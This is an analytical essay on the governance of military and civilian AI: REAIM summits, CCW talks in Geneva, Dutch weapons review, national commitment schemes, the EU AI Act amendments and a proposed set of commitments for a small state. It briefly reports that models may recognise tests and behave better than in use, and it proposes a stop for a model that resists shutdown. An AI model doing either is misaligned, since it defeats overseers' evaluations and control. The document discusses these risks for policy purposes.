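A government that doesn't build a frontier model can still rent or download one, but declining to build armed AI gives a country much less protection, because its enemies decide what to use against it. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, reports growing alarm over autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. These weapons can identify and attack targets with little or no human involvement. According to activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026),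 drones that can strike on their own have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widespread. A country that never wants to own such drones still needs to be able to shoot them down, and that requires sorting dozens of fast radar signals into drones, birds and airliners, which is a job for AI.

Allies add to the pressure to adopt military AI. Members of an alliance share radar data and divide targets among themselves, so a member whose equipment can't exchange data quickly enough leaves a gap in everyone's defences. Allies also have a reason to ask for restraint, since they don't want a partner's drones to attack their troops. The Dutch defence minister, Kajsa Ollongren, said the Netherlands would work with the EU and NATO to use AI responsibly (Government of the Netherlands, 2023).

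None of this requires a frontier model, so a country can buy or build AI for air defence without joining the race.

### Three summits

Middle powers and small states have led the main effort to agree on what responsible military AI means, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Dutch foreign and defence ministries held the first in The Hague, with South Korea as co-host. Their South Korean counterparts organised the second in Seoul, with Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain as co-hosts, and their Spanish counterparts organised the third in A Coruña.

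| Summit | States attending | States endorsing the text | Notable absences from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 80 | 57 | Russia, Israel |
| Seoul, September 2024 | 96 | 61 | China, India, Israel, Russia |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 85 | 35 on the day, 45 later | United States, China |

The share of attending states that endorsed the text at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits fell from roughly 71% to 64% and then to 53%. The endorsement figures come from *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (Just Security), *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024) and, for A Coruña, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) and *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Russia could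 not sign in Seoul because the organisers excluded it over its invasion of Ukraine, according to *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, 2024).

All three texts are voluntary, but they became more specific over time. REAIM's (2023) Call to Action, issued in The Hague, mostly recognises problems and invites states to write national strategies. Its signatories committed to keeping humans responsible and accountable for decisions made with AI. The Seoul text called for "appropriate human involvement" in developing and using military AI (DW, *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*, 2024). It also urged states to keep human control over decisions about nuclear weapons (Computing, *China refuses to sign agreement on AI control of nuclear weapons*).

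The Pathways to Action that REAIM (2026) issued in A Coruña reads more like instructions for a defence ministry. It calls for legal reviews of weapons that use AI, tests tied to particular uses, and structured training before troops use a system in operations. It also recommends audit trails, incident reports, clear chains of command and investigations after something goes wrong. One paragraph warns that AI may advance faster than the methods for checking it, and mentions artificial general intelligence and superintelligence.

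The A Coruña text doesn't mention nuclear weapons. A commission that grew out of the first summit had recommended a binding agreement on human control over their use, a permanent forum for talks, and a network of experts. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) finds none of these in the text. It also notes that every nuclear-armed state abstained on or voted against a 2025 UN resolution on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons.

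Observers give several reasons for the fall in support. Some delegates told Waldersee that poor relations between Washington and Europe made governments hesitant to sign anything jointly. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said more concrete policies made some states uncomfortable. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports one analyst's view that China found "responsible use" too vague and feared the rules would lock in Western countries' technological lead. These explanations could all be true, and nobody has shown which mattered most.

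Spain's list also shows how smaller states divided. Switzerland, South Korea, Singapore and Britain endorsed the text, while India and the UAE aren't on the list. Some of Russia's neighbours signed, including Finland, Norway and Ukraine, but Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are missing. Governments missing from the list may simply not have decided yet.

RSIS thinks middle powers could keep the summits going without either superpower, though nobody had announced a fourth summit when it wrote. The Netherlands and South Korea have also taken the subject to the UN General Assembly, where they sponsored resolutions in 2024 and 2025. The second resolution called for three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes the UN discussions as a new forum for rules on military AI.

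### The American-led declaration

The United States began a parallel effort in 2023, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Wang reported that 45 countries had joined by November that year, including Japan, Canada, the Netherlands, Singapore and South Korea, but not China. By March 2024, 54 had joined, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Austria, Bahrain, Canada and Portugal were to co-chair its three working groups with the United States.

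The declaration contains ten measures, many of which overlap with the A Coruña text.

| Subject | American-led declaration | A Coruña text |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Take appropriate steps, such as legal reviews | Conduct legal reviews of weapons that use AI |
| Human role | A responsible human chain of command, with senior officials overseeing high-consequence uses | AI that advises commanders should support human judgement, not replace it |
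| Testing | Rigorous tests within defined uses throughout a system's life | Similar tests, with certification where appropriate |
| Failures | Be able to disengage or switch off a system that misbehaves | Keep audit trails, report incidents and review operations afterwards |
| Openness | Publish the commitment and "appropriate information" about carrying it out | Share information voluntarily where national security allows |

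The American text has firmer commitments than the A Coruña text on switching systems off and on telling the public what a state has done, although each state decides what information is appropriate to release. The A Coruña text has stronger commitments on keeping records. Neither text requires a person to approve each attack.

In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks present the declaration as the start of a process that would lead to strong international norms. Steene helped develop it as an American official. Two years later in A Coruña, the United States, under a different president, declined to endorse a text with much of the same content. A smaller state that endorsed both texts can still follow them, but it can't count on American support for the norms to last from one administration to the next.

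### What Geneva decided in November 2026

Talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties, are the only ones that include the major military powers and could produce binding rules. The treaty already has five protocols on particular kinds of weapon. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

In 2023 the countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) asked a group of experts to draft elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons, leaving open whether it would be binding. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the group from 2024 and revised a draft at each session. The draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control" over weapons that choose and attack targets, ThePrint reported. Support for negotiating on the basis of the draft grew from 42 countries in September 2025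 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* lists Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria among the countries that joined during that period.

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September, but they made concessions to reach it. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that American and Russian negotiators had removed several safeguards from the draft.

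Before the November review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that members start negotiating rules on AI weapons. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, which the United States, Russia and Israel opposed. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but quotes the successive drafts in detail. The majority first wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By 2 a.m. on the last morning, the text offered only to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", and left its legal force undecided. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". An hour and a half later, both had been removed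 and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

The decision leaves open whether the rules will be binding, which weapons they will cover and how much human control they will require. It goes slightly further than the 2023 mandate because states must now work on the instrument itself, not just its elements. They have until 2028. The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the decision a significant achievement for disarmament, while a diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Farge it was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

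Smaller states can also negotiate a treaty among themselves outside the CCW, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They could then finish it without Russia's consent and set a standard for everyone else. But the states that make most of the weapons would probably stay out, so the treaty would mainly bind countries that were already willing to accept limits.

### From a Dutch promise to a Dutch weapon

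The Netherlands is a good country for studying how these commitments are put into practice. It started the REAIM summits, endorsed the A Coruña text and the US-led declaration, and chaired the expert group in Geneva. It also has a long-established procedure for reviewing weapons.

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which binds the Netherlands, requires a state studying, developing or buying a new weapon to check whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A Dutch ministerial order of 1978 set up a committee on international law and conventional weapons to advise the defence minister on such questions. Reviewers can examine a rifle's design and ammunition, but for a weapon that uses AI they also need to know how the software behaves where troops will use it. A software update may change that behaviour.

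The committee's existence and task are public. The ministry doesn't routinely publish its advice, so outsiders can't tell how many AI weapons it has examined, whether it has rejected any, or what evidence it relied on.

Testing provides that evidence. Under the A Coruña text, a state should link each system to the uses it has been tested for. A ship's gun that works well against missiles on the open sea may be unsafe in a harbour full of ferries, and its approval should include that warning. The Netherlands doesn't publish error rates or pass marks for individual weapons. Some secrecy is reasonable because an enemy could exploit a known weakness, but it also means that voters have to take the ministry's word that a weapon passed.

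Humans can keep authority over force without approving every shot. Dutch warships have for decades carried Goalkeeper, a Dutch-developed gun that can find, track and shoot down incoming missiles by itself once the crew has switched it to automatic. The missiles arrive too fast for anyone to approve each burst, so the crew exercises its authority by deciding when to switch the gun on, watching what it does and switching it off. "Context appropriate" control could allow this at sea, where there are few civilians, and still rule out a drone that hunts for vehicles in a town. The phrase doesn't settle the many cases between these two, so governments would have to settle the hard ones in their rules of engagement, which armed forces usually keep secret.

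Operators can only use that authority if their training prepares them to reject the machine's recommendations. The American-led declaration warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer too readily. An operator who has approved 500 correct recommendations in a row may hardly look at the next one. Exercises should include wrong recommendations, and instructors should record how often trainees catch them. The Netherlands could publish that figure without revealing much about the weapon.

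Records made after an attack are the last safeguard, and the Netherlands has handled this stage poorly. In June 2015 Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, killing at least 70 civilians. The government took more than four years to acknowledge publicly that its aircraft were responsible. This was an ordinary air strike, so it is not evidence about Dutch AI, but it shows that a state with legal advisers, trained pilots and an active parliament can still withhold information from the public. Audit trails help investigators only if a minister gives them access. An independent body with access to the logs, and a deadline for telling parliament about civilian deaths, would make the promise in the A Coruña text much more valuable.

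### Does restraint cost security?

Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister at the time of the A Coruña summit, told Waldersee that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma". Each would like responsible limits but doesn't want to restrict itself while its adversaries go ahead. The Call to Action in The Hague had already recognised that adopting AI late may put a country at a military disadvantage, and that adopting it too early may lead to accidental harm.

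Critics of restraint are right that human approval can cause delays. Suppose twelve drones fly towards a base at 50 metres a second and the radar first detects them 2 kilometres away, which gives the defenders 40 seconds before they arrive. If an officer needs five seconds to approve each shot, the base can fire at only eight drones, and four get through. The officer could avoid the delay by authorising the base's gun to fire at any drone in that part of the sky for the next minute, but it might then destroy a friendly drone.

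However, unreliable weapons also make a country less secure. Suppose a targeting system scans 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military. It recognises 95% of the military vehicles and wrongly identifies 2% of the civilian ones as military. It flags 95 military vehicles and 198 civilian ones, so about two in three of its proposed targets are wrong. An army that trusted the 95% figure would kill civilians and waste scarce missiles.

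Such mistakes can also kill allies. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery classified a returning British Tornado as an enemy missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. The British inquiry listed the Patriot's criteria for identifying missiles and its crew's training among the contributing factors. Better testing and training might have saved the aircraft without making the battery less useful against real missiles.

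The prisoner's dilemma therefore describes only some of these commitments. A state that tests its weapons, trains its operators and keeps good records benefits even if its enemies do none of this. These measures take money and time, and the delay can matter in a war where both sides change their drones every few weeks. Ukraine, which has more reason than any other signatory to worry about delay, still endorsed the A Coruña text. Its signature is encouraging but not strong evidence, because a voluntary text is easy to sign.

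Strict limits on what a weapon may do without human involvement pose a harder choice, and recent experience with landmines is discouraging. Russia never joined the treaty banning them, and the threat it poses led Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania to leave. Of the five, only Finland is on Spain's list. A country in their position could adopt the measures on testing, training and records immediately, and offer to accept tighter limits on autonomous attacks if its likely enemies do too. Small armed forces could reduce the cost by sharing test ranges and results with their allies, who already need to know how each other's weapons behave.

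## What national commitments contain and whether they can be checked

Dutch voters have to trust their defence ministry when it says an AI weapon passed its tests, while anyone with the skills can download Switzerland's Apertus model and check most of its builders' commitments. The other national programmes fall between these two in how easily outsiders can check them, and few state in advance what happens if someone breaks a commitment.

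### Seven countries compared

| Country | Promise | Made to | Who checks | What is public | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Lawful training data and full openness | Users and the public | Anyone with the skills | Parameters, code and data recipes | A corrected version; no set penalty |
| South Korea | Risk controls for the largest models and labels on AI output | The public | Science ministry | The law, but few results for named models | A fine of up to about $22,000, after a grace period |
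| India | Seven voluntary principles | The public | Companies and existing regulators | Whatever companies choose to report | Nothing new; older laws still apply |
| UAE | Secure handling of American chips | US government | Chip sellers and American officials | The rule and the list of approved recipients | Loss of licence-free chips |
| Singapore | Tests of AI products | Customers | Companies or testers they hire | The company's report, if it shares it | Customers may leave |
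| United Kingdom | Tests of frontier models | The public | AI Security Institute (AISI) | Selected results | Publicity; AISI can't block a release |
| Netherlands | Legal review and testing of AI weapons | Other states and parliament | Defence ministry's own advisers | The procedure, but not the advice | No set penalty |

Projects that are open about their work rarely face specific penalties for breaking their commitments. The Swiss team publishes the most, but a writer whose work it used wrongly would have to sue under ordinary copyright law. The Emirati company G42 has the most to lose because it needs American chips, but its promise protects American security and does nothing for people in Abu Dhabi. South Korea imposed its harshest penalty when it removed Naver from the national contest for borrowing two components, a violation unrelated to safety. In both the Emirati and South Korean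 cases, the party that controlled the chips enforced the rule it cared about most.

Many of the bodies that check these commitments also aren't independent of those they check. South Korea's science ministry funds the models it regulates, the Dutch advisers report to the minister who buys the weapons, and Singaporean firms can choose their testers. AISI is more independent because it doesn't build the models it tests, but it needs the developers' permission to test them before release.

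### Rules in twenty jurisdictions

These weaknesses are common. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, none of which has a frontier AI developer. The sample spans nine regions and includes Kenya, Peru, Japan and France. The researchers picked it by hand, partly according to the languages they could read, so its percentages don't describe middle powers in general.

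Five researchers searched for laws, official guidance, strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026. They looked for rules on general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task) in four areas: assessing serious risks, testing models, banning dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They usually counted each relevant section of a document as one provision. If a full search found nothing in an area, they recorded a confirmed absence, which distinguishes a country with no rule from one nobody has studied. AI tools helped extract the text, and outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

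The search produced 101 documents containing 382 provisions. Only 20 of the documents are binding law, and they contain 85 of the provisions, or 22%. The EU has 26 of these binding provisions and Brazil has 18. Nine jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own, although EU law binds two of them, France and Germany. The UAE's binding provisions apply only in a financial free zone in Dubai.

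| Area | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Fewer than a quarter of the provisions require anyone to send the assessment to a named authority |
| Testing | 6 of 136 provisions are binding; 90 let the party under test do the testing |
| Bans | 90 target a use, 24 an ability and 13 a harmful result; 56% don't mention how anyone would detect a breach |
| Incident reports | 19 of 27 provisions set no consequence for failing to report |

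Only two of the six binding testing provisions apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU and one in South Korea. (The paper's abstract mentions only the EU.) About eight of the 127 bans name an independent body to watch for breaches. One ban covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none covers an AI system's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

The number of provisions a country has is a poor guide to how strong they are. Britain has 44, one fewer than Australia, which has the most outside the EU. Twelve of Britain's are binding, but all twelve are in laws on online safety and crime, and none places a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model. South Korea has only 16, but they include duties that depend on how much computing a developer used. The computing threshold for these duties is ten times the EU's, and a model must also meet two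 other conditions. The developer of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ calculations would therefore be subject to the EU's strictest duties but not to South Korea's computing-based ones.

Eleven jurisdictions have set up a body to test AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Schwab and colleagues don't consider all of this a failure. Leicht argues that middle powers can do more by governing how people use AI than by trying to control foreign developers, and most of the rules in the study already apply to how AI is used.

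Companies can also face strong pressure to follow voluntary guidance. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Emirati banks could lose their licences if they ignored the central bank's guidance on AI. The study records what documents require, so it misses most of this informal pressure. Its four areas also draw on the EU's own AI law, which helps explain why the EU does best. It excludes military AI and companies' voluntary promises.

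### What the Seoul signatories did next

The best-known of those company promises date from May 2024, when 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each company promised to define the level of severe risk it would consider intolerable and explain how it would stay below that level. If it couldn't keep a model's risk that low, it would not develop or deploy the model. The companies also agreed to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

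Five signatories from outside the United States and China have since taken different paths.

| Company | Safety framework | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| G42 (UAE) | Published in February 2025 | Thresholds for biological and cyber threats; a pause in development if it can't secure a dangerous model |
| Technology Innovation Institute, or TII (UAE) | Not in METR's 2025 comparison of published frameworks | – |
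| Naver (South Korea) | Published in June 2024 | A review every three months, or sooner if a system's abilities have grown sixfold |
| Mistral (France) | Not in METR's 2025 comparison | – |
| Cohere (Canada) | Published in February 2025 | Mostly harms to business customers, such as insecure code |

G42's framework comes closest to the Seoul promise because it links a dangerous ability to a specific action. Cohere's focuses on harms its customers are more likely to encounter, with much less on catastrophic misuse. Mistral and Cohere signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. If they train a model large enough to fall under the EU's strictest rules, the code gives them more detailed duties than the Seoul promise did. G42, Naver and Cohere also commented on drafts of the second International AI Safety Report, according to Bengio and colleagues.

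These companies have not yet faced much competitive pressure to break their promise to stop. Schwab and colleagues estimate that neither Mistral nor Cohere has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, the level the researchers use to define a frontier model. A company well behind the frontier gives up little by promising not to release a catastrophically dangerous model. Publishing a framework also doesn't show whether the company followed it. To check that, outsiders would need the test results for each release and some way to confirm them.

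The Seoul commitments did have a deadline, so anyone could see in February 2025 which companies had missed it.

### The Paris Call has no deadline

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026, covers more than the Seoul commitments did. Governments, researchers and companies promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public collection of their non-sensitive findings. Developers also promised to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

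None of these promises has a deadline. Developers will support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and each can argue about what is appropriate. Governments and companies agreed to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with incident reports, which doesn't commit them to creating one. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text is too weak. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

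Even the list of signatories differs between government sources. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries and ten companies. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone but left out the Japanese company Sakana AI. The declaration was open to new signatories, which explains the additions but not the omission. Mistral and Cohere are on both lists, and G42, TII and Naver are on neither.

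The wording differs too. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) call for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The Canadian text leaves out verification. The omission may be a drafting slip, but it matters because verification would let outsiders check the other promises.

The signatories could fix much of this without a new summit by setting a date for the first shared test results and publishing a yearly list of who had contributed. A company would face no fine for missing the date, but its customers would know if it did.

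### The EU AI Act under pressure

A law should be harder to abandon than a declaration, and the EU's AI Act is the best available test of this. The Act began taking effect in stages in August 2024. In July 2026, a few days before many of its duties were due to start, the EU amended it through the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Part of the AI Act | What the EU changed | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Bans, for example on social scoring | Kept, and added bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material | February 2025; new bans from December 2026 |
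| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | Kept | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Telling people about AI and labelling its output | Kept, with four extra months for some existing systems | August 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | Delayed by 16 months | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | Delayed by 12 months | August 2028 |
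| Staff knowledge of AI | Weakened | Already in force |

The EU narrowed some duties as well as delaying them. Employers no longer have to ensure that staff understand AI to a sufficient level, but they must still take measures to support their learning. The original duty had applied since February 2025, although an unofficial guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, says the EU rolled back nothing already in force. Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which decides whether AI inside a product counts as high-risk, so that it no longer covers software that only improves a machine's convenience or efficiency.

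The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay mainly to missing technical standards and unprepared national authorities, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. Without an agreed way to measure a requirement, a hospital supplier can't easily show that it complies.

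Competition played a part too. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that the language surrounding the changes included "protecting Europe's competitiveness". She considers the original law too demanding and the changes mostly cosmetic, and argues that they only gave Brussels more time. The official and political reasons could both be true, since late standards gave governments that already wanted a lighter law a respectable reason to postpone it.

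The European Commission proposed to start the high-risk duties only after confirming that the standards were available. Parliament and the member states rejected this and chose fixed dates, according to the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Fixed dates protect better against endless delay, because companies help to write the standards and could have gained time by finishing late. But if the standards still aren't ready in December 2027, the EU will again face pressure to delay the duties.

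Frontier developers must still assess and reduce serious risks from their most capable models and report serious incidents, and the AI Office can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, some providers of high-risk systems must now report serious incidents directly to the AI Office, which should make patterns across countries easier to see.

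The EU kept the rules that mostly affect a few large foreign companies and postponed those that affect thousands of European ones. More regulation survived than we would expect if competition destroyed it, but the delay leaves ordinary people less protected. An applicant whom an AI system unfairly rejects for a job in early 2027, for example, will have to rely on older laws. A smaller country should expect similar pressure to postpone its rules as soon as they begin to cost its own firms money.

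### A set of commitments for a country of ten million

The seven commitments below would suit a hypothetical country of ten million people that trains a modest open model and buys access to frontier models for its hospitals and ministries. It spends $80 million a year on this programme: $25 million on computing, $23 million on staff and data, $20 million on foreign models and $12 million on safety. The figures in the commitments are illustrative, and the last column shows what governments or companies already do and what would be new.

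| Commitment | Checker | Deadline | Consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tests for any model within 10 percentage points of the best open model on cyber or biology tests | A foreign testing institute | Results 30 days before release | The computing centre withholds the parameters | Practice: outside tests. Proposal: the threshold and the power to block |
| Training data that respect websites' refusals, including for past years | Data protection authority, using a random sample | Source list on release day; replies to complaints in 30 days | No release until the team removes the data | Practice: the Swiss filter. Proposal: the audit |
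| 15% of the budget for safety | National audit office | Every March | The treasury holds back computing money | Proposal |
| Reports of serious incidents and near misses | National cyber agency | 72 hours; 30 days for near misses | Fines for contractors, frozen funds for public bodies | Practice: 72-hour reports in data protection. Proposal: near misses |
| Frontier contracts that require test results, notice of changes and a fallback | Procurement office | Before signing and after each major update | No payment, then cancellation | Practice: Japanese checks on suppliers. Proposal: fallback drills |
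| An explanation and human review of decisions that AI helped to make | Ombudsman, then the courts | 30 days | The decision lapses if the agency misses the deadline | Practice: review of some automated decisions in Europe. Proposal: automatic lapse |
| A stop if the model gives a beginner serious help with a biological weapon or resists shutdown | A board that parliament appoints | Pause in 24 hours; ruling in 60 days | The project loses its computing | Practice: similar company promises. Proposal: a public board with this power |

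The testing threshold is based on the model's ability because a computing threshold would miss this model. Even Apertus used too little computing to reach the EU's or South Korea's threshold. Suppose the best open model solves 60% of a set of cyber tasks. If the national model solves 35%, it adds little to what criminals can already download, so the team's own tests are enough. If the next version solves 52%, the team has to send it abroad for testing.

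With a relative threshold, every developer could justify a dangerous release by pointing to somebody else's, so the stopping condition applies whatever others have released. Testers would check it by comparing what beginners can do with and without the model. Schwab and colleagues found this kind of test in only two of their 101 documents. They found tests of whether people can stop or override a system in only two jurisdictions, Australia's New South Wales and India.

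The foreign institute would need the model without its safeguards for at least a month. Independent testers of frontier models say they often get only days. Even a month of testing would be inconclusive because, as Bengio and colleagues warn, models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave better than they would in use.

The safety budget comes to $1.20 a person, roughly what Britain spends per person on AISI. The audit office would need a strict definition of safety, or the team could meet the target by relabelling ordinary work as safety work. The definition should cover outside tests, protection of the parameters, incident investigations and research on controlling the model, but not work such as making the chatbot answer faster.

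An incident rule has to name the recipient, the trigger, the deadline and the consequence. In the imagined country, the operator would tell the cyber agency within 72 hours of learning that the model had contributed to a death, a serious injury, major damage or a serious violation of someone's rights. Schwab and colleagues found only three provisions with both a deadline and a consequence, two in EU law and one for Brazil's courts. No jurisdiction in their study has a binding duty to report near misses. India's guidelines suggest encouraging such reports by promising not to punish the people who make them. The imagined country would penalise an operator only for hiding a near miss.

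Procurement terms give a small country some influence over companies it can't regulate, but no contract with a supplier can stop Washington from repeating the June 2026 order. Hospitals and ministries should therefore switch to the national model for a day twice a year and record what fails. They would learn whether the model is a usable backup, with much less disruption than if they found out in a crisis.

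Appeals matter most when an agency cuts off someone's income. If the agency fails to review its decision within 30 days, the decision lapses and the payments resume. This deadline gives the agency a reason to employ enough reviewers, which a general promise of human oversight wouldn't do.

Fines do little when the state owns the project, because they move public money from one account to another. Withholding chips or blocking a release hurts the people running the programme much more. The computing centre should therefore hold the parameters and answer to the board, not to the ministry that ordered the model. Board members should serve fixed terms so that a minister can't replace them after an unwelcome decision. They also have to decide before release, since nobody can recall an open model.
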